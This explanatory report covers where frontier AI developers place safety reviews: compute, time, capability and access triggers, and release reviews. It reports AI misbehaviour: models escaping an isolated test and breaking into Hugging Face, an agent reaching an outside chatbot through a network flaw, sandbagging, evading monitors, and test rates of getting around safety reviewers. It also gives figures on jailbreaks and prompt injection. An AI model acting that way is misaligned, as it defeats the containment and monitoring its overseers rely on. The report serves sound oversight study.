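# Safety checkpoints in frontier AI development: where reviews are placed and why they move

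## What a safety checkpoint is

A safety checkpoint, or review gate, is a point that work on an AI model may not pass until someone with authority has judged the safety evidence sufficient. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, place these reviews during training, before employees use the model in their work, before customers get it, and when a product already on sale changes. The practice is only a few years old. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its rules to September 2023.

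Early discussion centred on release, because that is when people outside the developer get access to a model. A review at release now looks late for some dangers. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and announced that it had paused some training for that reason.

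### The four parts

Every checkpoint has a trigger (the event or measurement that requires a review), evidence, a person or group with authority to decide, and a consequence if the evidence falls short. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules on severe harm, contains all four.

A new or updated deployment triggers a review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that earlier safeguards do not already cover. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give someone with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The amount of computing used in training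 or the time since the last review can also trigger a review.

OpenAI's staff write two reports as evidence. A Capabilities Report gathers the results of automated tests run on every covered model before deployment. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. An internal panel reads the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides.

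The consequences of failure depend on the threshold. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That clause stayed hypothetical for over a year, until September 2026, when OpenAI named Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

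### Evaluations, monitoring and snapshots

Three other things are easy to confuse with a checkpoint.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the results as evidence that forms one input to a "holistic judgment". There is good reason to leave room for judgement, because results can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A test reveals only the ability that testers manage to draw out, a process called elicitation, so OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound. A high score on a stand-in task also does not prove that a model could do the real task. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, but a less cautious company could continue after seeing the same score. The UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*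 says that evaluations "inform better decisions" about training, securing and deploying models.

Monitoring means continuously watching a model's activity for harmful behaviour. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI says the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. Monitoring lets work continue unless an alarm goes off, whereas at a checkpoint work stops until someone agrees that it may continue.

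A snapshot is a saved version of a model partway through training. Engineers also call this a "checkpoint", which causes confusion. OpenAI promises to "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" for review if it forecasts a severe risk before release, and the word there could mean either a snapshot or a point of review. Training software can save snapshots on a schedule, without anyone making a judgement. Snapshots give evaluators something to test before the model is finished.

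### How a model gets made, and what it can reach

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In pretraining, software adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model takes no actions at this stage. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or finding an answer, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. During these tasks the model runs code and uses tools, so often that no person looks at each step.

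Researchers also put models to work in contained settings, sometimes at large scale. OpenAI had 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) work on a single math problem. Employees outside the research teams get the model later, and customers get it after them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The table breaks the path into smaller steps and follows OpenAI's arrangements where companies may differ.

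| Step | Who can use the model | What the model can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The engineers who run the job | Nothing, since it only predicts text |
| Reinforcement learning | Researchers and their training software | Code and tools in a closed environment; at OpenAI, no internet |
| Contained research use | Researchers | The same closed environment, sometimes with many copies working together |
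| Staff use | Employees doing ordinary work | At OpenAI, the internet, Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure |
| Limited release | Customers whom the company has vetted | Whatever those customers connect to it |
| General release | Members of the public and organisations | Whatever any user connects to it |
| Later updates | Existing and new customers | Possibly more than before, if the update adds tools or features |

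The biggest jump in the right-hand column comes at staff use, well before any customer is involved. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containing the model. Once employees use it, the company depends more on the model's own good behaviour, on filters and on monitoring. So before letting a model out of containment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning.

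Limited release is a stage between internal use and general release. OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity abilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and has a similar programme, Rosalind, for life scientists. Even after general release, OpenAI's rules call for a new review if a company decision, such as letting customers retrain a model on their own data or publishing its weights, means the old reports no longer apply.

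### Three routes to harm

Whether a review comes in time depends on how the harm would happen. A customer could misuse the model, a thief could steal it, or the model could do something harmful by itself. OpenAI plans for each of these separately, with different protections due at different times.

Misuse begins mainly at release, when more people can use the model, although a malicious employee could misuse it earlier. OpenAI requires a model rated High in biology to have protections against misuse in place before external deployment, and a review shortly before release works well for checking them.

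A thief needs only a model's weights, which become worth stealing once training has made the model capable. That may be long before the company has a product to sell. A thief who runs a stolen copy on private machines also escapes the developer's monitoring and account bans. OpenAI therefore requires security controls for models it rates High in capability while they are still in development. If a developer first reviewed security just before release, the weights would be exposed until then.

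A model can itself take harmful actions as soon as it is able to act, which means during reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI's 2025 rules partly address this by requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to the developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity capability.

AI models can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full ability. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model OpenAI had no plans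 to release did most of the hacking. Even a strict pre-release review would not have applied to that model.

### Frontier safety policies and the people who decide

The published rules that create these reviews are called frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

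A company can have a safety policy without having a checkpoint. All twelve policies METR examined contain some provision for accountability, but METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere's is the only one with neither. Under a policy like that, staff can assess a model thoroughly, but the policy doesn't state when a bad result would stop the work.

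Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework", but California and the European Union now require large developers to have written safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet those requirements, alongside its older *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document sets a lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

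At OpenAI, a panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The board, which is above the chief executive, can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information.

The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the policy works. Version 3.0, from February 2026, adds a rule for decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these decisions need approval from Anthropic's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects board members. The rule makes sense because a company in a race may be tempted to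 justify a risk by saying that others are already taking it, and someone besides its managers should have to be persuaded.

### Two hard cases

The Safety Advisory Group does not fit the definition neatly, because it can only advise. OpenAI says explicitly that its leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The checkpoint is therefore the whole process, in which the chief executive or a delegate must make a decision and considers the group's recommendation among other factors. The group's review alone does not qualify, because OpenAI can release a model over the group's objection.

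This is a real gate, though a weaker one than the elaborate paperwork might suggest. The person who judges the evidence is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the board's power to reverse a decision may take effect only after the model is in use. The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, so it can require a review but can't control the outcome.

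The other case is an automatic alarm that stops a training run. If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system halts the job and pages the security team. The alarm has a trigger and a consequence, but it is monitoring rather than a checkpoint. Nobody has to approve the run for it to continue, and training carries on as long as the monitors detect nothing.

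A rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026 comes close to being a checkpoint. When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. As at a checkpoint, the work stops unless staff can justify continuing, but here that burden of proof applies only after something has looked wrong.

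Restarting training after an alarm can involve a checkpoint. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the network's address system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors caught it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes after that, and the job stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. If someone had to judge those repairs sufficient before training resumed, the alarm had created a new checkpoint.

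In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

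## What sets off a review: compute, time, capability or access

Even a thorough review can be useless if it happens at the wrong time. Developers have used compute, time, capability and access to trigger reviews, and each trigger makes sense only if danger grows in a particular way.

A compute trigger requires a review once training compute has grown by a set factor, such as two or four. A company that relies on it assumes that dangerous capabilities rise fairly smoothly with training scale. A time trigger requires a review after a set number of months. It suits risks that build up through many small improvements, none of which would prompt a review on its own.

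A capability trigger is a test score that staff choose in advance as an early warning. A model that reaches it must be examined more closely. This works if an ability shows up in tests before it is strong enough to do harm. An access trigger requires a review before someone new uses the model, or before the model gains access to something new, such as the internet or a company's source code. This assumes that danger rises in steps, because the same model can do more damage when connected to more people and systems.

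Companies have always combined these triggers. In 2023 they relied mainly on compute and time, but under the rules of late 2026 they rely mainly on capability and access.

### The first published rules

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, promising to test its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training. Anthropic's first policy, published three months earlier, called for tests at every fourfold increase and also every three months. In May 2024, Google DeepMind set its testing interval at a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training after pretraining). The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the doubling rule and noted that Anthropic had promised to check only every two doublings.

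Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. Under Anthropic's definition, a K-fold increase means that a pretrained model has improved as much as if the developer had trained the older model with K times the computation. For example, if a better training method lets a model match one that used four times as much computation, effective compute has risen fourfold, even though the actual amount of computation is the same. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science, and called the measurement method an open research question.

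To see how much difference the factors make, suppose a company trains a new model with 100 times the effective compute of its last one, in a run of 100 days at constant speed. The run has used as much effective compute as the old model's total after one day, twice as much after two, and so on.

| Rule | Days on which a review falls due | Number of reviews | Growth between the last review and the end of the run |
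|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 1.6-fold |
| Every fourfold increase | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 1.6-fold |
| Every sixfold increase | 6, 36 | 2 | 2.8-fold |

The factor a rule uses sets the largest increase in compute that can go unreviewed. The doubling rule gives twice as many reviews as the fourfold rule, but in this example the extra ones fall on days 2, 8 and 32, and the last review comes on day 64 under both. If the increase were 50-fold instead, the last review would come at 32 times the old model's compute under the doubling rule and at 16 times under the fourfold rule.

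The early reviews are also too close together to do properly, with three in eight days. According to a summary titled *OpenAI preparedness framework*, each round involved fine-tuning a model to bring out dangerous abilities and then testing versions with and without safeguards.

### The safety buffer

If a rule leaves gaps between tests, a model might pass one test and become dangerous before the next. A safety buffer addresses this by making the tests give warning early. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability.

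Say a model passes at an effective compute of C. If the buffer is right, the model cannot be dangerous before 6C. The next test is due at 4C, which leaves a 1.5x margin for finishing the tests and acting on the results.

Whether a spare factor of 1.5 is enough depends on how fast the company is progressing. Anthropic's example of ordinary progress is ninefold growth a year, from three times as much computing and methods three times as efficient. At that pace, the spare factor lasts about 67 days. If the pace doubled, which in Anthropic's terms means 81-fold growth a year, it would last about 34 days. Anthropic later wrote that testing should ideally finish within about a month of falling due, which would leave about five weeks to spare at the ordinary pace but only a few days at the faster one.

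The calculation depends on estimating how much more training a model would need to develop a dangerous ability, which Anthropic found it could not do.

### Anthropic checks its own compliance

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy in the first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, which gave staff time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had pushed teams to keep running tests when they could have been making the tests more comprehensive and improving their methods.

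The three-day delay hardly matters. A more serious problem was that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). A test without them can miss an ability even if staff run it on time. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that the tests had greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

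The other finding was that, in one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. Staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Anthropic judged the danger minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. Whether improvement will stay smooth is still uncertain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

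Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer from the October 2024 policy with informal forecasts. By the 2025 text, Anthropic had staff estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. If a model was just under a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but an outsider can check a sixfold buffer far more easily than an informal forecast.

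Anthropic was also judging itself in 2024. Its current policy commits it to commissioning an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Effective compute measures improvement in a pretrained model, but many important gains now come after pretraining. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". A modest amount of reinforcement learning can teach a model to use knowledge it already has to carry out a long task. The model may become much more useful to an attacker even though total compute barely increases.

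Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a large one can give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. OpenAI therefore requires a new review for a distilled model that turns out unexpectedly capable, however little compute went into it.

A model can also do more without further training. With more time, many attempts or thousands of copies working together, it can solve problems that it would fail to solve in a single quick attempt. Its weights stay the same, so a trigger based on training compute won't prompt a new review. A test covers this only if testers allow the model as much running time as a determined user would. OpenAI aims to do so by testing at the highest-capability settings with the best supporting software available.

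Anthropic's 2025 rule required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic measured these later improvements in months because it had no better unit.

Requiring a review after six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever comes first, brings reviews forward when compute grows quickly. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so the time limit comes first. If it grows 81-fold a year, it would grow ninefold in six months, but the fourfold rule would require a review after about 115 days. The combination still fails if a few weeks of reinforcement learning produce a sharp jump in ability, because little time would have passed and little compute would have been added.

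One advantage of compute is that a developer knows the planned total before training starts, so it is useful for deciding which models deserve attention at all. OpenAI notes that its Frontier Governance Framework, unlike its Preparedness Framework, depends on compute thresholds set in law.

### Early warnings from tests

If capability is what matters, it seems a natural trigger for a review. OpenAI staff set "indicative thresholds" for automated tests beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have become dangerous. After seeing the results, the Safety Advisory Group can decide whether the model has crossed the real threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model or a laboratory study of whether it helps people do biological work.

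Astra went through a similar sequence in 2026. By 18 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed that it was. The early warning was useful because the company had begun strengthening its safeguards before it was sure. OpenAI's written rule is also to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

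Anthropic was worried about models that could automate AI research, and it used easier tasks as an early warning. Until 2026, its policy allowed staff to rule out this ability by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could do them would not necessarily be dangerous, but Anthropic would then have to start testing for research automation directly and aim to have stronger security nearly ready.

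Such early warnings get harder to use as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This change of trigger was sensible because staff can usually tell whether a new model is more capable than an old one, even when they disagree about whether it could replace a researcher.

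Two well-informed groups can also disagree about whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

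Research automation is hard to define, and Anthropic says its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic counts the threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged, since that trend might simply continue. This reasoning is defensible, but it means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

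Some capability triggers also go off late by design. OpenAI rates a model Critical in self-improvement if it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of its 2024 length and this pace is sustainable for several months. Several generations might go by before anyone could confirm that from the record. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent better at research than any human scientist. Anthropic's definition covers a doubling of progress that the company observes or expects, so the company can act on a forecast.

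A test result can set off a review only if someone has run the test, so a capability trigger always depends on a schedule or event that prompts testing. The result also has to reflect what the model can do. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real conditions, as a problem it is still studying. It plans to find elicitation methods that overcome the problem or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

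### Changes in access

Access triggers avoid most of these measurement problems because they don't require a theory of how abilities grow. A company knows in advance when it will give a model to 5,000 employees, for example, so staff can hold the review before those employees get access.

OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It also requires a review for an AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it.

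A review set off by wider access can miss a model that becomes more dangerous while its access stays the same. During reinforcement learning, a model may keep the same tools throughout but become far better at using them. No employee decided to widen the access of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so no such decision could set off a review. OpenAI wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would put a review inside the research stage.

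Small changes to a model's access can also add up. A company might connect a model to the staff calendar in March, the code repository in April and the payments system in June, and judge each addition too minor for a review. Periodic reviews address this because the reviewer has to look at everything the model can reach by then.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Anthropic lists version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, as current. The February rewrite replaced the schedule of tests for each model with Risk Reports that cover many models at once.

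Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly deployed as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports examined. It always covers internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment.

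Two events call for Anthropic to analyse a single model separately between reports. The first is publicly deploying a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model in those analyses, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the new analysis.

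These rules combine time, capability and access, but they leave gaps. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and the model may already have been in use for some time. If a model goes into use the day after a coverage date and Anthropic does not consider it significantly riskier, its first Risk Report could come about seven months later, because the current report can take up to 30 days to come out and the next one follows six months after that. A public model will normally have a system card, the document that accompanies a release, but Anthropic weighs the risks of its models together in the Risk Report.

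Anthropic added the coverage date in July so that authors would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. As it did in 2024, it gave up some timeliness to get better analysis.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, deployments, changes in use and unexpected gains in ability trigger reviews. The framework no longer includes the old doubling rule and sets no fixed interval for testing models. OpenAI promised to review the framework itself at least once a year, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

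OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still has a time rule, under which OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old model long after its successor is released. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

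Google DeepMind dropped its fixed numbers in 2025. Its revised framework calls for regular tests of its strongest models and extra tests for any model that might show an exceptional jump. It keeps a buffer but doesn't specify its size. Staff set the alarm so that it should go off before a model can reach a dangerous level between two rounds of tests. A later revision that year extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

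### How often to look: an illustration

Engineers use a simple model to decide how often to inspect machinery, and it helps show what is at stake in choosing between a three-month and a six-month interval. The numbers here are invented.

Let T be the number of days between reviews. Each review costs c, so reviewing costs c/T per day. New dangers arise at random at a rate of r per day. A danger that arises between two reviews goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, and does harm costing h on each of those days, so the expected harm per day is rhT/2. The total is

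c/T + rhT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a review costs $2 million, a new danger arises once every 500 days on average, and an undetected danger costs $0.1 million a day. The cheapest interval between reviews is then 141 days, and the total cost is about $28,000 a day, half for reviews and half for harm. If the cost of an undetected danger rises 25-fold, to $2.5 million a day, the interval falls by a factor of five, the square root of 25, to 28 days. A developer whose models are becoming more capable should therefore expect to review more often, though less than in proportion to the harm.

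The exact interval matters less than one might think. Doubling it from 141 to 282 days raises the total cost by only 25 percent.

The formula assumes that every review catches every danger present. If a review catches a danger only with probability p, the danger goes unnoticed for T(1/p − 1/2) days on average, because each miss adds another full interval. Reviews every 90 days that catch half of all dangers leave each one unnoticed for 135 days on average, compared with 110 days for reviews every 180 days that catch 90 percent. Anthropic's decision to double its interval could therefore have brought dangers to light sooner, but only if the catch rate rose substantially. If the extra time raised it only from 50 to 60 percent, the average would rise to 210 days. Anthropic's account gives no figures for the catch rate.

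Repeating a flawed test may help even less than the formula suggests. The formula treats each review as an independent chance to detect an ability, but a team that leaves out the same elicitation technique each time will probably keep missing the same ability. More frequent reviews can also leave staff with a backlog.

The model fails when harm is irreversible. It assumes that finding a danger stops the damage, which is roughly true of a faulty filter that staff can repair but not of stolen weights, because nobody can recover every copy. Suppose that a danger does all its harm, H, at the moment it arises. The cost per day becomes c/T + rH, and T no longer affects the harm. This cost is lowest with no inspections, because an inspection after the harm is done can't prevent it.

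Such harm calls for a review beforehand, and the calculation is different. If a step would cause harm H with probability q, and a review would catch the problem, the review is worth holding when qH is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay. Leaving delay aside, a $2 million review is worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion loss is greater than 1 in 500, or if the chance of a $200 billion loss is greater than 1 in 100,000.

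Periodic reviews can still help prevent irreversible harm if a warning sign comes first. If a detectable ability appears 120 days before the dangerous one, and a round of tests takes 30 days, then starting a round at least every 90 days will reveal the warning sign in time. This is a safety buffer measured in days, and it has the same weakness as before, since setting it requires knowing how long the warning will be.

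A mandatory pause can also make room for a review. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would include risk assessment, testing and limits on the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a new frontier model is trained. That is two to three times the month that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for a round of tests. The pause would remove the pressure to finish tests early, but it would begin only after training, too late to address anything a model does while it is still learning.

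## Review before public release

After a public release, the company knows little about the model's new users, some of whom want to do harm. OpenAI publishes its findings on severe risks with each frontier release, a practice it confirmed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### The case for release as the main checkpoint

Four claims support making release the main checkpoint: outside users cause most of the harm, the finished model is the one to test, a release is hard to undo, and a launch date gives reviewers leverage.

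The claim about outside users is strongest for misuse, because a company has not vetted most of its customers and a determined attacker can keep trying until something works. It is weaker for harm that a model does by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI did not know about it for a week. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would probably have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had good enough protections but had reduced them for its own test. A review could have correctly approved the customer safeguards without preventing the break-in.

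Laboratories have good reason to test the finished model, since further training can change what a model can do and how it behaves. But tests can miss problems that appear in ordinary work. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Limited use by employees revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A laboratory that waited until the release review to look for problems would have had only the old tests to run.

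How hard a release is to undo depends on what the company releases. If it publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it quickly, but doing so upsets paying customers and cannot take back a weapon design or attack method the model has already given someone.

A company can reduce this risk by releasing in stages. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited group of organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first, with paying customers and software developers following "in the coming days". The wider version is also more restricted. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, it refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show how to attack a flaw). The restriction probably protects the public more than the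 staging does, because a few days is very little time to learn from the first users.

One argument for review before launch is that reviewers have more leverage then, because they can still withhold something managers want. After launch, managers have less reason to listen. But a launch date can also put pressure on reviewers. The Sun Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet the May 2024 launch date that the company's leaders had set for GPT-4o. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before testing began. Fortune (2024) reported "relentless pressure" to introduce GPT-4o and o1, and said OpenAI had timed the GPT-4o demonstration to upstage Google.

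A launch date therefore helps reviewers only if they can get it moved. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra came some weeks late, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly because staff took extra time on safety.

### A release review step by step

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its review shows how the process works for a model with dangerous abilities.

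**Capability tests.** Staff first establish what the model can do, because its abilities determine which safeguards it needs. OpenAI told Axios on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. eWeek describes two of the tests. In one, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox (the isolated area meant to contain untrusted code) and run commands on the computer. In the other, it combined flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain greater control over it.

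**Safeguard tests.** Staff then test how well the protections work, usually one layer at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI tested the model without the public version's filters to see how well it resisted jailbreaks by itself. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show whether Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only the kind it was trained on.

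Another test let an automated attacker read Astra's answers and adjust its attacks. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker was allowed. This standard is sensible because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

OpenAI also tested Astra's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower figures are better.

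| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted targets outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, under the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

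OpenAI designed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where they should not look. Astra solved the assigned problem 1.3 percent of the time and never attacked the planted targets.

These are large improvements, and Astra could not have trained on the tests in the first two rows, because OpenAI built them after its training had finished. But a model that scores zero may still misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving. OpenAI cautions that the planted-target result gives limited evidence about other tasks.

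Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI told it to underperform in tests without being caught, it could. It was less likely than Sol to reveal wrongdoing in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. OpenAI found this mostly by telling Astra to evade its monitors, so the findings do not show that it hides things on its own initiative. They still make good test results less reassuring, because reviewers are less able to check whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

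Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 prompt injections to test a version of Astra with safeguards on. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to redirect an AI agent. Over 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5 percent of attacks on Astra succeeded at least once, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol.

A low success rate over 15 attempts does not rule out success for a more persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an 8.5 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt. An attacker who made 100 attempts would then succeed at least once about 45 percent of the time. Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so the actual figure could differ.

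Outside testers have since become a more regular part of the process. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

After reading the Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving the deployment, doing more tests or strengthening the protections. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. The record of foreseeable changes is especially useful because it helps staff tell when an old approval no longer applies.

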